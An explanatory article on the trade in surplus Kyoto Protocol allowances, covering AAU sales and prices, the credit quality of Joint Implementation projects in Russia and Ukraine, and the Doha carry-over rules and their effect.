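The 2008 sales were worth $276 million and the 2009 sales $2.0 billion. The 2008 volume may leave out Poland's reported December deals with Ireland and the World Bank, since Hungary and Slovakia alone sold 23 million AAUs that year. The 2009 volume includes 15 million Slovak AAUs that Japanese power companies bought through a resale.

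Carbon Pulse's *Poland revives AAU trade as private holders saddled with worthless units* (2015) puts the total at at least 400 million by August 2015, including 138 million from Poland, which it names as the largest seller. This was a small part of the trade in surplus allowances. IGES, a Japanese research institute, counted 1.74 billion AAUs and project credits that former communist countries had transferred abroad by the end of 2013.

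#### Why the price fell

The recession reduced demand first. In a single year, Kossoy and Ambrosi cut their forecast of how many foreign credits governments and companies would use by 2012 from about 1.63 billion to 1.22 billion. In January 2009 a broker heard of AAU offers at €3–5, and the Czech government postponed an auction because prices were falling.

But the recession alone does not explain the collapse in price. Most of the deals signed in 2009 were at about €10. The financial crisis had also hurt the supply of project credits, because developers could not raise money, and slow UN procedures made the average project in a developing country wait more than three years for its first credits. Forecasts for the supply of these credits fell by about 440 million, slightly more than forecasts for demand. Buyers who worried about late deliveries turned to AAUs, which already existed.

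In 2010 the price dropped to €5–7 for two further reasons. First, governments had nearly finished buying. Japan's government signed one contract in fiscal year 2010 and none after that, because it expected to meet its target. Second, the European Commission was proposing to ban or restrict the carry-over of AAUs after 2012, which encouraged sellers to find buyers while they could. Latvia stopped offering AAUs because the price was too low, but Estonia, Poland and the Czech Republic kept selling.

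The price fell below €1 when project credits finally arrived in large numbers. A project credit and an AAU both cover one tonne towards a government's target, so governments have no reason to pay much more for one than the other. Already in early 2010, Kossoy and Ambrosi expected 1.225 billion project credits by 2012, about as many as buyers needed. After allowing for signed contracts and their likely deliveries, they estimated the remaining demand at 231 million, while sellers hoped to sell more than 1.8 billion AAUs.

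The timing suggests that the recession created the oversupply, delays in project credits hid it for a year or so, and a later surge in credits pushed the price close to zero. By the end of 2012, several of the main buyers had pledged not to buy surplus AAUs for the next period.

### Whether the trade was legitimate

Nobody seriously disputes that the sales were legal, but people disagree about what the treaty was supposed to achieve. *Hot Air Trading under the Kyoto Protocol* (Woerdman 2005) separates two tests of whether a climate treaty works. Under the formal test, it works if total emissions stay within the agreed limit. Under the ethical test, countries must also refrain from legal and profitable actions that would make emissions higher than they would otherwise be. Sales of hot air pass only the formal test. As in the earlier example of two countries, the first test compares emissions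 with the cap, and the second compares them with emissions without trade.

Woerdman's main defence of the trade is that the targets themselves depended on the right to trade. Critics take the targets as given when they ask what a sale adds to emissions. The United States had at first signalled that it would only stabilise its emissions, and it accepted a 7% cut once it could expect to buy cheap allowances from Russia and Ukraine. Without hot air, Woerdman argues, governments might have agreed on weaker targets, perhaps weaker by more than the whole surplus, or failed to agree on a treaty.

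The first of these possibilities looks doubtful given the quantities involved. The United States emitted a little under 7 billion tonnes a year, about twice as much as Russia, so moving from stabilisation to a 7% cut meant a reduction of about 2.4 billion tonnes over five years. The Russian and Ukrainian surplus was well above that even in the central forecast of 1998. For the bargain to offset the surplus, other buyers would also have had to make large concessions, or the United States would have had to hold out for a target above its 1990 emissions. The possibility of no treaty at all is harder to dismiss, since Russia and Ukraine had little other reason to join.

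The bargain also lost much of its value when the United States withdrew in 2001, because the surplus remained in the treaty without the American emissions cut it had helped to secure. Defenders can reply that Russia and Ukraine had kept their side of the bargain and that changing the rules afterwards would have been unfair to them.

EU policy shows how governments came to accept the trade. In 1999 the EU proposed a numerical limit on the use of trading. Most of the key officials Woerdman interviewed said the main reason was fairness, since rich countries should not "buy their way out", and the second was hot air. Yet 40% of them personally disagreed with the proposal, and officials generally accepted that the United States would not have taken on a target without hot air. After the American withdrawal, Japan and Canada could credibly threaten to leave too, and the EU dropped its resistance.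 Woerdman describes hot air after that point as a "necessary evil" that kept countries in the treaty, which explains the EU's change of position but does not answer the ethical objection.

At UN talks, eastern European governments with surplus allowances to sell argued that their emissions really had fallen and that the reason did not matter. Woerdman cites the Russian economist Igor Bashmakov, who saw the surplus as fair compensation for cuts that came with economic collapse. That is a reasonable claim about who deserves the money, but it does not show that paying them reduced emissions, because most of the fall had happened before governments adopted the treaty.

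Economists add that trade is efficient. A price on allowances rewards any country that cuts emissions for less than the price, including one with a surplus, because every tonne it avoids leaves it another AAU to sell. This works only if the extra AAU sells at a worthwhile price. At €10 it might have paid for some cheap improvements in Russian or Ukrainian industry, but at €0.24, or with billions of AAUs unsold, it paid for almost none.

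Kossoy and Ambrosi found that AAUs competed directly with project credits, so critics overstate their case when they assume that every AAU sold replaced a cut in the buyer's own emissions. In 2009 AAU sales rose by 132 million, while new purchases from projects in developing countries fell by 193 million, though a shortage of finance also contributed. A buyer that chose AAUs over project credits may have withheld money from a wind farm or a landfill gas plant. How much the climate lost then depends on whether the project would have gone ahead anyway.

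In later negotiations, the right to sell a surplus lets likely buyers accept stricter limits, as the defenders say, but it also gives likely sellers a reason to demand looser ones. Woerdman therefore thought it naive to treat hot air as a problem of only the first period. He expected developing countries to seek generous limits if they joined the system, and some rich countries to welcome this because it would make their own compliance cheaper.

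## Joint Implementation: surplus allowances sold as project credits

Surplus AAUs also reached buyers as emission reduction units (ERUs), the project credits of Joint Implementation (JI). Companies in the EU's carbon market could use ERUs but not AAUs. By March 2015, host countries had issued 872 million ERUs, almost twice the number of AAUs sold directly. Ukraine and Russia had issued about 90% of the ERUs. These figures come from *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015), a Stockholm Environment Institute study commissioned by the Austrian, Finnish and Swiss governments.

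### From AAU to ERU

The developer of a project first writes a design document, estimating what the site would emit without the project (the baseline) and arguing that the project would not go ahead without income from credits. The developer chooses and pays an auditor to check the document. The host government and at least one buying country must then approve the project.

Once the project is running, the developer reports its emissions and an auditor verifies the reduction. For each tonne reduced, the host government converts one AAU in its registry into an ERU and transfers it to the buyer. Up to a limit on foreign credits, a company in the EU market could hand in an ERU instead of an EU allowance and so emit one more tonne. Companies had used more than 560 million ERUs this way by April 2015.

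The conversion prevents double counting. If the host kept its AAU, the same reduction would count once as a credit for the buyer and again as lower emissions in the host's accounts.

These conversions account for most of the AAUs that left Russia and Ukraine. Russia issued 266 million ERUs, about 5 million of them for forest projects, which use a different kind of Kyoto unit. The other 261 million match the fall in Russia's AAUs, so it probably sold no AAUs directly. Ukraine's 503 million ERUs account for all but about 100 million of the AAUs it transferred. Its direct sales were likely smaller than that remainder. Ukraine also gave developers AAUs for some reductions made before 2008, which may explain part of the difference.

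### Who pays for a false claim

Suppose countries C and D each hold 100 AAUs. Without any climate policy, C would emit 110 tonnes and D would emit 60. Each country converts 10 AAUs into ERUs for a project and sells them to a foreign buyer, who uses them to emit 10 more tonnes.

| Host and project | Host's emissions without JI | Host's emissions with JI | Buyer's extra emissions | Change in total |
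|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, project cuts 10 tonnes | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| C, project cuts nothing | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| D, project cuts 10 tonnes | 60 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| D, project cuts nothing | 60 | 60 | 10 | +10 |

C has 90 AAUs left in either case. If the project is worthless, C must cut another 10 tonnes at home or buy units abroad, so its government has a financial reason to check the claim. D also has 90 AAUs left but needs only 60. D loses nothing from a worthless project unless it could have sold the AAUs it gave up or used them later, and few sellers could find buyers for all their AAUs.

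Germany's record fits this reasoning. It did not expect a large surplus when crediting began in 2008, and it rejected 45 projects and approved 25. Most of the rejected projects captured methane from coal mines and already received public subsidies. Kollmuss and colleagues rated the environmental quality of 97% of German credits as high but had significant concerns about more than 80% of those from Russia and Ukraine.

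Poland is an exception. It could expect a large surplus, yet 70% of its credits came from removing nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants, a type of project the researchers rated highly. Polish law excluded projects already in place, and EU law prevented credits for cuts it already required. Even so, in the last days of 2012 Poland approved eight wind power projects, most of which had been running for more than three years. A surplus removes one reason for a country to check projects' claims, but other rules can partly make up for this.

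### Track 1 and Track 2

JI had two approval procedures. Under Track 1, the host government set its own rules, decided whether reductions were additional and issued the credits without international review. Under Track 2, a UN body called the Joint Implementation Supervisory Committee set the rules and could review a project before registration and again before each issue of credits.

Negotiators intended Track 2 for countries whose emission accounts did not meet the conditions for Track 1, but most countries met those conditions and could choose either track. The conditions concerned bookkeeping, as they did for direct sales of AAUs, so a large surplus did not trigger closer supervision.

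Track 1 produced 97% of all ERUs. It was cheaper, with no UN fee until 2011, while Track 2 projects paid $0.10 to $0.20 per tonne of annual reductions. Developers also told Kollmuss and colleagues that they considered Track 1 less strict. Projects that started under Track 2 and later switched to Track 1 account for 16% of all ERUs.

Most Track 1 countries relied on auditors that the UN committee had accredited, but the committee could discipline those auditors only for Track 2 work. One developer, Global Carbon, complained to the committee about lax audits by Bureau Veritas, a large certification company. The committee could not act because the projects were under Track 1.

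Bureau Veritas verified 75% of all ERUs. In the researchers' sample, 77% of the projects whose design it had approved made implausible claims of additionality, compared with 12% for all other auditors. Part of this difference may be because it audited nearly all the coal waste projects in Ukraine. On the day the study came out, a company spokeswoman said she was not aware of it and would try to respond, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* (2015).

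Track 2 had a better mix of projects, with 54% of its credits coming from nitric acid plants. But this is weak evidence that its reviews worked well. The committee reviewed only nine of 52 projects and rejected one. Developers with doubtful projects may have chosen Track 1 instead.

### Testing 60 projects

Kollmuss and colleagues drew a random sample of 60 from the 642 projects and programmes registered by April 2014. The sample was representative of expected credits by host region, track and project type. Six of the 60 had no public design document, which left 54 to assess.

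The researchers first checked how long after starting a project the developer had sought JI status. If the delay was no more than three years, they accepted that credits could have influenced the decision to go ahead. They called a delay of three to five years questionable and a longer one implausible. They then checked the developer's arguments for additionality, such as profit calculations, and put projects that were questionable on both counts in the "not plausible" group.

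| Claim of additionality | Projects | Share of the sample's ERUs |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 12 | 14% |
| Questionable | 16 | 12% |
| Not plausible | 26 | 73% |

The profit calculations were often weak. To show that a project needed credits, developers had to show that its expected return without them was below the minimum an investor would accept. That minimum averaged 15.8% in the JI sample, compared with 9.3% for similar projects in developing countries. One Russian project had an expected return of 22.7% without credits and still passed, because its developer had set the minimum at 25%. Of 18 projects with a reported expected return, ten would have failed at the average minimum for developing countries.

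Timing is the stronger evidence. JI allowed developers to claim credits for reductions as far back as 2008, even if the government approved the project years later. Projects approved in 2012 produced 71% of all ERUs, and all of these projects claimed credits for earlier years. One Ukrainian project went from first endorsement to the issue of credits in less than 40 days.

Russia approved no projects until 2010, so even developers who had counted on JI credits from the start had to wait for approval. In their separate analysis of Russia, the researchers therefore treated only claims that went back more than four years as suspicious. These still covered 62% of Russian ERUs.

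The 73% figure is approximate. The ratings depend on judgement and public documents, and 14 large projects with implausible claims supplied 68% of the sample's credits, so a few different projects in the sample could have changed the result noticeably. The researchers also examined the six largest project types, which produced 84% of all ERUs. They rated five of the six, accounting for 80% of all ERUs, as low or questionable. The same people made both assessments, but the second also drew on national statistics, which make the case against the largest type especially strong.

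#### Coal waste in Ukraine

Heaps of mining waste in eastern Ukraine contain leftover coal and can catch fire. The 78 projects that dealt with these heaps received 219 million ERUs, about a quarter of the world total. Most of them dug out the coal for use in power stations and claimed credits for preventing fires and for replacing coal from mines.

According to the design documents, surveys had found that 78% of the heaps in the Luhansk region and 83% in the Donetsk region were burning or had burned at some time. Developers used these figures as the share of the *coal* that would have burned, and assumed that it would all have burned during the crediting period. If eight out of ten equal heaps had caught fire and each had lost a tenth of its coal, only 8% of the coal would have burned, but the developers' method would put it at 80%.

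The claimed quantities of coal are also hard to believe. Kollmuss and colleagues calculated that the projects would have had to extract about 24 million tonnes a year, or around 30% of Ukraine's coal production. Ukraine's emissions inventory left out fires in waste heaps, although the agency in charge of the inventory also approved JI projects.

The largest type of JI project in Russia used oil-field gas that companies would otherwise have burned off. One such project received 77 million ERUs, more than any other JI project in the world. Six projects that had operated for more than six years before their first audit received 90 million of the 117 million ERUs for this type.

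### The gas plants that produced more waste

A companion study by Schneider and Kollmuss, also from 2015, found a different problem at two Russian chemical plants. The plants made a refrigerant, which creates HFC-23 as a waste gas, and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), some of which escapes during production. Both are powerful greenhouse gases. Burning them earns nothing except credits, so the projects were probably additional. But as Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* explains, destroying one tonne earns thousands of credits, which can be worth more than the destruction costs. A plant could therefore profit by producing more waste gas and burning it.

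Two of the three projects at first used a UN method that tied credits to past levels of waste. They dropped this safeguard in June 2011, retroactively to January 2010, when an ERU still sold for more than €10. Waste output had risen abruptly in the second quarter of 2011 and stayed high. Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product, which higher sales cannot explain. The third project never had a safeguard, and its waste output also rose above past levels.

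Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of all the credits they received for periods without safeguards. The plants burned the added gas, so most of the harm came from the excess credits, which allowed buyers elsewhere to emit more.

Projects of this kind do not always receive too many credits overall. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* covers research on HFC-23 plants in developing countries, where excess credits for some plants may have been offset by too few for others. But in Russia, waste output rose at both plants and for both gases.

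### The estimate of 600 million tonnes

Kollmuss and colleagues concluded that JI may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes. The main figures behind the estimate are that about three quarters of ERUs were probably not additional and that about 95% came from countries that could expect a large surplus. The researchers defined a large surplus as average emissions in 2003–2007 more than 20% below the Kyoto target. Applying both shares to the total gives a figure close to theirs:

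872 million × 0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 620 million tonnes

The same calculation for the 560 million ERUs used in the EU market gives about 400 million tonnes. According to Carbon Pulse, that is around a third of the total reduction in the market's cap planned for 2013–2020.

The estimate assumes that the host countries could not have used or sold the converted AAUs later. If they could have, JI would mainly have caused emissions to happen earlier, as in the carry-over example above. The assumption is reasonable because Russia took no target for 2013–2020 and Ukraine was unlikely to need its old surplus.

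The researchers also made a more doubtful assumption, comparing actual emissions with what they would have been if buyers had met their targets at home. As with AAU sales, many buyers would probably have used credits from developing countries instead, so the harm depends on how many of those credits represented real cuts. Research on offsets in general gives little reason for optimism. A co-author of a review published by Oxford's Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment said that almost everything in 25 years of offsetting had failed.

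The estimate could also be too low, because projects that were additional could still receive too many credits, as the Russian gas plants did. There is strong evidence that most Russian and Ukrainian ERUs represented no new cuts, but 600 million tonnes is a rough estimate of their effect on the climate.

### Replies from hosts and developers

Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the findings in the BBC's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*. He said auditors had validated all the projects, their additionality had been proved, and they had followed the rules. He is right that the rules allowed credits for past years and let governments judge projects themselves. But the Protocol also required reductions to be additional, and an auditor's approval is weak evidence of that when nobody supervised the auditor.

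A Ukrainian official told Kollmuss and colleagues that the agency "did not make a big issue of additionality". A developer conceded that steel projects in Russia and Ukraine did not need the credits financially, but argued that JI had brought climate change to the attention of company boards. That attention may have had some value, but it did not offset the buyers' emissions.

Other developers saw themselves as victims of the system. They reported that some projects in Ukraine waited many months for approval while others got it within days. Some said they had to transfer their credits through selected intermediaries, which sometimes kept up to half. Transparency International's *Fraud in the Kyoto Protocol Joint Initiative Carbon Credits Scheme* repeats a Guardian source's claim that approval depended on "connections and side payments". These remain allegations. In Darby's *Russia, Ukraine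 dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate*, Zhezherin said only that the researchers suspected corruption, and Kollmuss told the BBC that they could not prove fraud.

Konrad Raeschke-Kessler, vice-chair of the UN committee, pointed out that the criticism mostly concerned projects outside the committee's supervision. The committee had been recommending a single track with international oversight since 2011.

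### The EU closes its market

The EU first sought reform through the UN, where any country could block a change. It then restricted which credits its own companies could use, banning HFC-23 credits and, in 2013, barring Russian and Ukrainian ERUs that had not passed verification under Track 2.

The restrictions came too late to keep out most of the doubtful credits. Carbon Pulse reports that Russia and Ukraine issued large numbers of ERUs in late 2012, as the EU was moving to ban them. Russia eventually removed its 300 million limit. Ukraine issued more than five times as many ERUs in 2012 as in 2011.

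This rush helped push the price of an ERU from more than €12 in 2010 to less than €0.10 in early 2013. The low price hurt good projects most. Paperwork and audits cost about €50,000 per project, so at €0.20 per ERU a developer had to sell 250,000 credits to cover them. A coal waste project with 10 million credits would still have brought in €2 million for work the company had already done. Projects that needed the income to keep running, such as some that captured landfill gas in Ukraine, were no longer viable.

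By August 2015 JI was "effectively dormant", as Darby put it. Host countries could not issue more credits until enough governments had ratified the second commitment period. Most countries were also already doing better than their targets and had little need to buy credits.

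## The Doha rules and the fate of 13 billion unused allowances

Buyers had almost stopped paying for surplus AAUs by the end of 2012, but the units had not expired. Kyoto's original rules let countries carry all of them over into the second commitment period, 2013–2020. Governments meeting in Doha in December 2012 kept this right but severely limited what countries could do with the carried-over units.

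### Why carry-over threatened the second period

Point Carbon estimated the surplus at 13.1 billion AAUs, more than a thousand times the unmet demand it found. Carbon Market Watch's *G-77 and China Proposal on the Carry-over Rules of Kyoto Surplus Units* (2012), a briefing by the campaign group formerly called CDM Watch, cites a forecast that weak targets and lenient offset rules in the second period would add another 3.6 billion by 2020. By using all of the old surplus, countries could have met Kyoto targets until 2026 without any climate policy, according to the group's *Doha on AAUs*.

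A narrower comparison counts only the countries that took second-period targets, which excludes Russia. *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* (Kollmuss 2013) gives projections for each of them. Without new policies, the EU, Australia, Norway and a few smaller countries would exceed their targets by about 1.3 billion tonnes over the eight years. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine would have 2.7 billion new AAUs to spare. Together, all these countries also had 5.7 billion surplus AAUs from the first period, so supply would have been more than six times demand.

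Carry-over could also make a stricter target meaningless. The EU had offered to deepen its 2020 cut from 20% to 30% if other countries did enough. Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-post Evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, calculated that the EU's old surplus equalled more than 10% of base-year emissions for each of the eight years. The EU could have accepted the 30% target under Kyoto without any further cuts by covering the whole difference with old AAUs.

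### The rival proposals of 2012

Developing countries wanted to restrict the surplus, and in May 2012 the Alliance of Small Island States, the African Group and Brazil made three proposals for doing so. The UNFCCC's *Analysis of quantitative implications of options for addressing the surplus and carry-over* (2012) estimated how much of a surplus of 13,244 million units each proposal would leave available.

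The small island states wanted to put every old unit in a reserve and let countries use very few of them. A country could draw on its reserve only if its new allotment was lower than its 2008 emissions multiplied by the number of years in the period, and it could use only enough units to cover 5% of the difference. For example, a country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 2008 would have a total of 800 million over eight years. If it received 700 million AAUs, the difference would be 100 million and it could use 5 million old units.

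The African Group would have admitted a country's surplus to the reserve only if the country's new target was below its 2008 emissions. The country could then sell 2% of its reserve each year. Half of the proceeds would pay for emission cuts at home, and half would go to the Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change. The country could also use old units for its own compliance, up to 1% of its new allotment. Any units left at the end would be void.

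Brazil tried to separate hot air from more recent reductions. It proposed that a country whose first-period allotment was larger than five times its 2007 emissions could keep only the surplus that came from emissions falling below the 2007 level. This would have removed almost all of the surplus that Russia and Ukraine had gained from the economic collapse of the 1990s, although reductions caused by the 2009 recession would still have counted. Brazil also proposed cancelling any part of a new allotment that exceeded a country's 2012 emissions multiplied by the number of years in the new period.

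| Proposal | Old units available in 2013–2020 (million) | Share of old surplus | New AAUs cancelled (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small island states | 177–180 | 1% | 0 |
| African Group | 407–408 | 3% | 0 |
| Brazil | 1,325 | 10% | 5,558–6,831 |

The ranges reflect weaker and stronger versions of the targets countries had offered. Of the three proposals, Brazil's was the most generous with old units, but it was also the only one that dealt with new hot air.

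In September Brazil presented a joint text for the G77 and China, the main group of developing countries at UN talks. It put all old AAUs and ERUs in a reserve, did not provide for trade in them, and let a country use them only for emissions above its new allotment. It kept Brazil's cut-off at 2012 emissions and cancelled whatever remained at the end of the period. Carbon Market Watch expected countries to use about 1 billion old units under these rules, including 800 million CDM credits. Shortly before Doha, Switzerland proposed its own text, which Kollmuss describes as an attempt to protect the treaty's environmental effect while keeping the talks moving.

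### What the surplus holders objected to

Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Poland opposed restrictions. Ukraine added a note to its target in the treaty text, rejecting any cancellation of, or limit on, what it called "legitimately acquired sovereign property". Grubb, in *Why it's wrong to label the Kyoto Protocol a disaster*, explains that Russia did not see its allowances as free, because they reflected an extremely painful economic collapse.

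If an AAU is property, its owner can reasonably expect to keep it when the accounting period ends. According to Kollmuss, most governments instead treated AAUs as a currency that exists only for meeting Kyoto targets. That view fits the treaty better, because a country without an emission limit has no use for an AAU. But governments had also bought AAUs for hundreds of millions of euros under rules that allowed full carry-over, so sellers had some reason to complain when the rules changed.

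Poland mattered most because, as an EU member, it could block a common EU position. For three years it prevented EU governments from agreeing on any limit, while Germany, the United Kingdom and Denmark pressed for strict ones. The EU reached a compromise only on the tenth day of the two-week conference, and the final decision closely followed it.

### The settlement

The text appears in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties serving as the meeting* (2013). It kept the G77's reserve but dropped the cancellation of leftover units and allowed a little trade. Four rules governed the old surplus:

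- **Carry-over.** A country with a second-period target could carry over all its unused AAUs. They went into a separate account, the "previous period surplus reserve". CDM credits and ERUs stayed under the older limit, which for each type was 2.5% of the country's first-period allotment.
- **Use.** A country could take AAUs out of the reserve only at the end of the second period, and only to cover emissions above its new allotment. It could not sell its new AAUs and then comply with old ones.
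- **Purchase.** A country could buy units from other countries' reserves up to 2% of its own first-period allotment. The limit applied to the buyer, so a seller could in principle sell everything it had.
- **Exclusion.** Only countries with second-period targets could trade units valid for the second period. Russia, Japan and New Zealand had declined targets, and Canada had left the treaty.

The purchase limit was tight. Norway's first-period allotment was about 250 million AAUs, so it could buy about 5 million unused AAUs from that period, compared with a projected shortfall of 89 million tonnes for 2013–2020.

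The exclusion affected far more units, because it kept Russia's whole surplus of more than 5 billion out of the market, though it did not formally cancel those units. The decision also did not settle what would happen after 2020 to units that participating countries still held.

### Article 3.7ter

The rules on old AAUs would have achieved little if countries could have created new hot air by choosing weak targets. Governments therefore added a paragraph to the treaty, Article 3.7ter, which cancels part of an allotment if it is too large:

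AAUs cancelled = second-period allotment − 8 × average annual emissions in 2008–2010

If the result is negative, the country loses nothing. The rule resembles Brazil's proposal but replaces 2012 with an average of three earlier years. Countries had already reported their emissions for those years, so none could raise the average by emitting more.

Ukraine's case shows how the rule works with the limits on old units. Ukraine offered a target of 76% of 1990 emissions, or 706.5 million tonnes a year. Its emissions averaged 389.9 million tonnes a year in 2008–2010, and Kollmuss gives a projection of 442.1 million a year for 2013–2020. The second column shows the result if Ukraine instead set its target at its 2008–2010 level, about 42% of 1990 emissions.

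| Ukraine, 2013–2020 (million tonnes or AAUs) | Target of 76% | Target of 42% |
|---|---|---|
| Allotment before Article 3.7ter | 5,652 | 3,119 |
| Cancelled under Article 3.7ter | 2,533 | 0 |
| New AAUs left | 3,119 | 3,119 |
| Projected emissions | 3,537 | 3,537 |
| Shortfall | 418 | 418 |
| Old AAUs it may use | 0 | 418 |
| Still to cut or buy | 418 | 0 |

Under the weaker target, Ukraine would have had to cut emissions or buy units while holding about 2 billion old AAUs. It could use these only for emissions above its official allotment of 5,652 million, and Morel and Shishlov calculated that its emissions would have to average 79% more than in 2008–2010 to reach that level. Under the stricter target, Ukraine would have lost no new AAUs and could have used its old ones. This gave surplus holders a reason to accept realistic targets, but Ukraine would have had to agree to a 58% cut from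 1990 after offering 24%.

Kollmuss points out that a country like Ukraine could partly get around the restriction by selling old AAUs to a country with a tight target and buying that country's new AAUs in return. The 2% limit on purchases would have kept such swaps small.

#### Who lost AAUs

Across all participants, the rule would have cancelled about 3.6 billion AAUs, 98% of them from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Eastern EU members had received similarly generous allotments, but the EU declared that the rule would apply to its joint target and not to each member, and on that basis it lost nothing. Applied country by country, the rule would have cancelled 2.7 billion EU AAUs, including 723 million of Romania's and 437 million of Poland's.

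The three non-EU countries therefore had grounds to call the settlement unequal. The single limit shared by EU members, which the EU could cite in its defence, does not help explain why Ukraine should lose AAUs that Romania could keep. That limit meant a surplus in Romania would allow more emissions in Spain or Italy without raising the EU total. The three countries also complained that governments had adopted the settlement over their objections, and they threatened to stay out of the second period.

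Kazakhstan had no target in the first period, so in 2013 it asked whether the rule applied to it (UNFCCC's *Request from Kazakhstan for clarification of the text of Article 3* (2013)). The answer came in Paris in December 2015. According to the draft in UNFCCC's *Clarification of the text in section G (Article 3, paragraph 7 ter)* (2015), the rule did apply, but former communist countries without a first-period target would get back AAUs, up to the number they had lost, if their emissions exceeded the reduced allotment. Kazakhstan stood to lose 695 million AAUs and was likely to be 290 million short, so it could recover all 290 million. That would cover its own growth but leave no surplus to sell.

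A UNFCCC technical paper from October 2013, almost a year after Doha, listed other basic questions that governments still had to answer, such as whether the "assigned amount" in Article 3.7ter included carried-over units and when countries had to make the cancellation.

#### How much the rules would achieve

On paper, Article 3.7ter turned a new surplus of 2.7 billion AAUs into a shortage of 2.2 billion. The actual shortage was smaller, because that figure leaves out unused AAUs from the first commitment period. The EU accounted for 0.7 billion of the shortage but had 2.9 billion of these older AAUs.

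In *Impact of the Doha outcome on surplus emission allowances*, Chen, Gütschow and colleagues modelled old and new units together. They estimated that developed countries' emissions would be 4 to 5 percentage points lower than otherwise, assuming countries outside the second period met their own targets at home. Most of the effect came from the cap based on past emissions. Without it, participants could have emitted as much as they liked until 2020 and still had units left over.

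However, the cap applied only to countries that chose to join. The amendment did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it was meant to govern.

### Promises not to buy, and cancellations

Seven buyers, counting the EU as one, attached declarations to the Doha decision. Australia, Japan, Monaco and Norway said they would not buy AAUs carried over from the first period. Liechtenstein promised not to acquire them for compliance, and Switzerland promised not to use any from other countries. The EU declared only that its climate legislation did not allow carried-over AAUs to be used to meet its 2020 targets.

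The promises not to buy old AAUs were political statements with no penalty for breaking them, and some made little difference. Japan had no second-period target, so the new rules already barred it from buying. The EU's wording also left room for indirect use. During the first period, an AAU backed each EU company allowance, and companies could keep unused allowances for later years. Kollmuss estimated that the EU might need up to 2 billion old AAUs to back the allowances companies carried forward.

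Even so, the declarations probably did more than the 2% limit to end the trade. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were the only participants outside the EU's joint target that had not renounced purchases, and Ukraine already had more old AAUs than it could use.

Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom went further. During the Paris climate conference in December 2015, they announced that they would cancel about 635 million surplus AAUs from the first period, roughly 5% of the total surplus. Russia and Ukraine did not join them. The five countries gave up little, because EU law kept them from using the units for their 2020 targets and hardly anyone wanted to buy them. But cancelling the units meant that no later government could try to bring them into a new agreement.

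The UNFCCC's *Report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2025) shows that 24 countries had carried over 3.88 billion AAUs, 172 million ERUs and 141 million CDM credits by September 2025. The AAUs amount to about 30% of Point Carbon's estimate of the surplus. Governments still disagreed about carry-over for countries without second-period targets, so the legal status of Russia's 5.1 billion units remained unresolved almost 13 years after Doha.

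The disagreement no longer has much practical importance. The deadline for settling second-period accounts passed on 9 September 2023, according to EU Monitor. In October 2025 the UN secretariat warned that the central transaction log would shut down by the end of that year unless governments agreed a budget for it. There is no third commitment period in which anyone could use the units.

### Whether the first period worked

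The surplus also makes the first period harder to judge. All the countries that took full part eventually complied, but nine would have missed their individual targets without foreign units. Grubb, a professor of energy and climate policy at University College London, puts the nine countries' combined excess over their targets at only about 1% of the average annual emissions that the treaty capped. All the participating countries together would have comfortably met their joint target even without traded units.

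Shishlov and colleagues found that the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their combined limit, and estimated that hot air accounted for 2.2 billion of this. An earlier report by two of the same researchers, Morel and Shishlov, explains that they counted as hot air the fall in former communist countries' emissions between the base year and 1997, the year of the Kyoto conference, because the treaty could not have caused it. Shishlov and colleagues also estimated that the United States and Canada would have reduced the margin by 1 billion tonnes a year if they had taken part. The remaining rows of the table are calculated from these figures.

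| Case | Emissions compared with the joint limit (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| Actual result | 2.4 below |
| Hot air removed from the limit | 0.2 below |
| United States and Canada included | 1.4 below |
| Both changes | 0.8 above |

Only both changes together would have broken the joint limit. CDM credits, at 0.3 billion tonnes a year, could not have filled the gap. Morel and Shishlov, who left out forests and land use, put the gap at about 1.2 billion.

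The sums assume that countries would have emitted the same amounts under a tighter limit, but scarcity would have raised the price of units and led to more cuts. The last row therefore means that a treaty with all its original members and no hot air would have required real effort beyond what countries made, not that it would have failed. The treaty that took effect required hardly any effort from the group as a whole.

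Grubb draws a more favourable lesson, arguing that full compliance shows the force of international law even without a central enforcer. He notes that meeting the targets cost the EU less than 0.1% of its GDP, and that emissions in both the EU and Japan were at least 20% lower than central projections made after the Kyoto conference. The recession explains part of that difference. Japan is the best evidence for his argument, because it spent heavily on foreign units when it could have left the treaty, as Canada did.

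Morel, Shishlov and Bellassen (2014), in *Dōmo arigatō Kyoto*, are more sceptical about legal force. The penalties for missing a target were largely hypothetical, and Canada withdrew without facing any. They see bad publicity as the main sanction. Full compliance is less impressive when the country furthest from its target can leave before the final count. They conclude that hot air badly damaged the treaty's credibility, and think it may explain why governments traded so few AAUs with each other.

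### Surplus under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced Kyoto's negotiated limits with targets that each country sets for itself. It did not at first settle whether a country could count past overachievement towards its new target. Australia planned to do so. It had promised to cut emissions by 26% to 28% from 2005 levels by 2030, and government projections in December 2019 showed that it needed a further 395 million tonnes of reductions over the decade to reach the 26% target. It expected to have a surplus of about 411 million tonnes from the two Kyoto periods, enough to cover the gap.

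Part of that surplus arose in much the same way as hot air. A special Kyoto rule let countries include emissions from land clearing in their base year if their land and forests had been a net source of emissions in 1990. According to Morel and Shishlov, this raised Australia's base-year emissions by 31.6%. Australia's target also allowed an 8% increase in the first period. The Doha rules provided for carry-over between Kyoto periods, not into a different treaty, and using the surplus would have let Australia claim to have met its 2030 target with almost no further cuts. Supporters of the plan could still say that Australia had beaten its Kyoto targets under rules that everyone had accepted.

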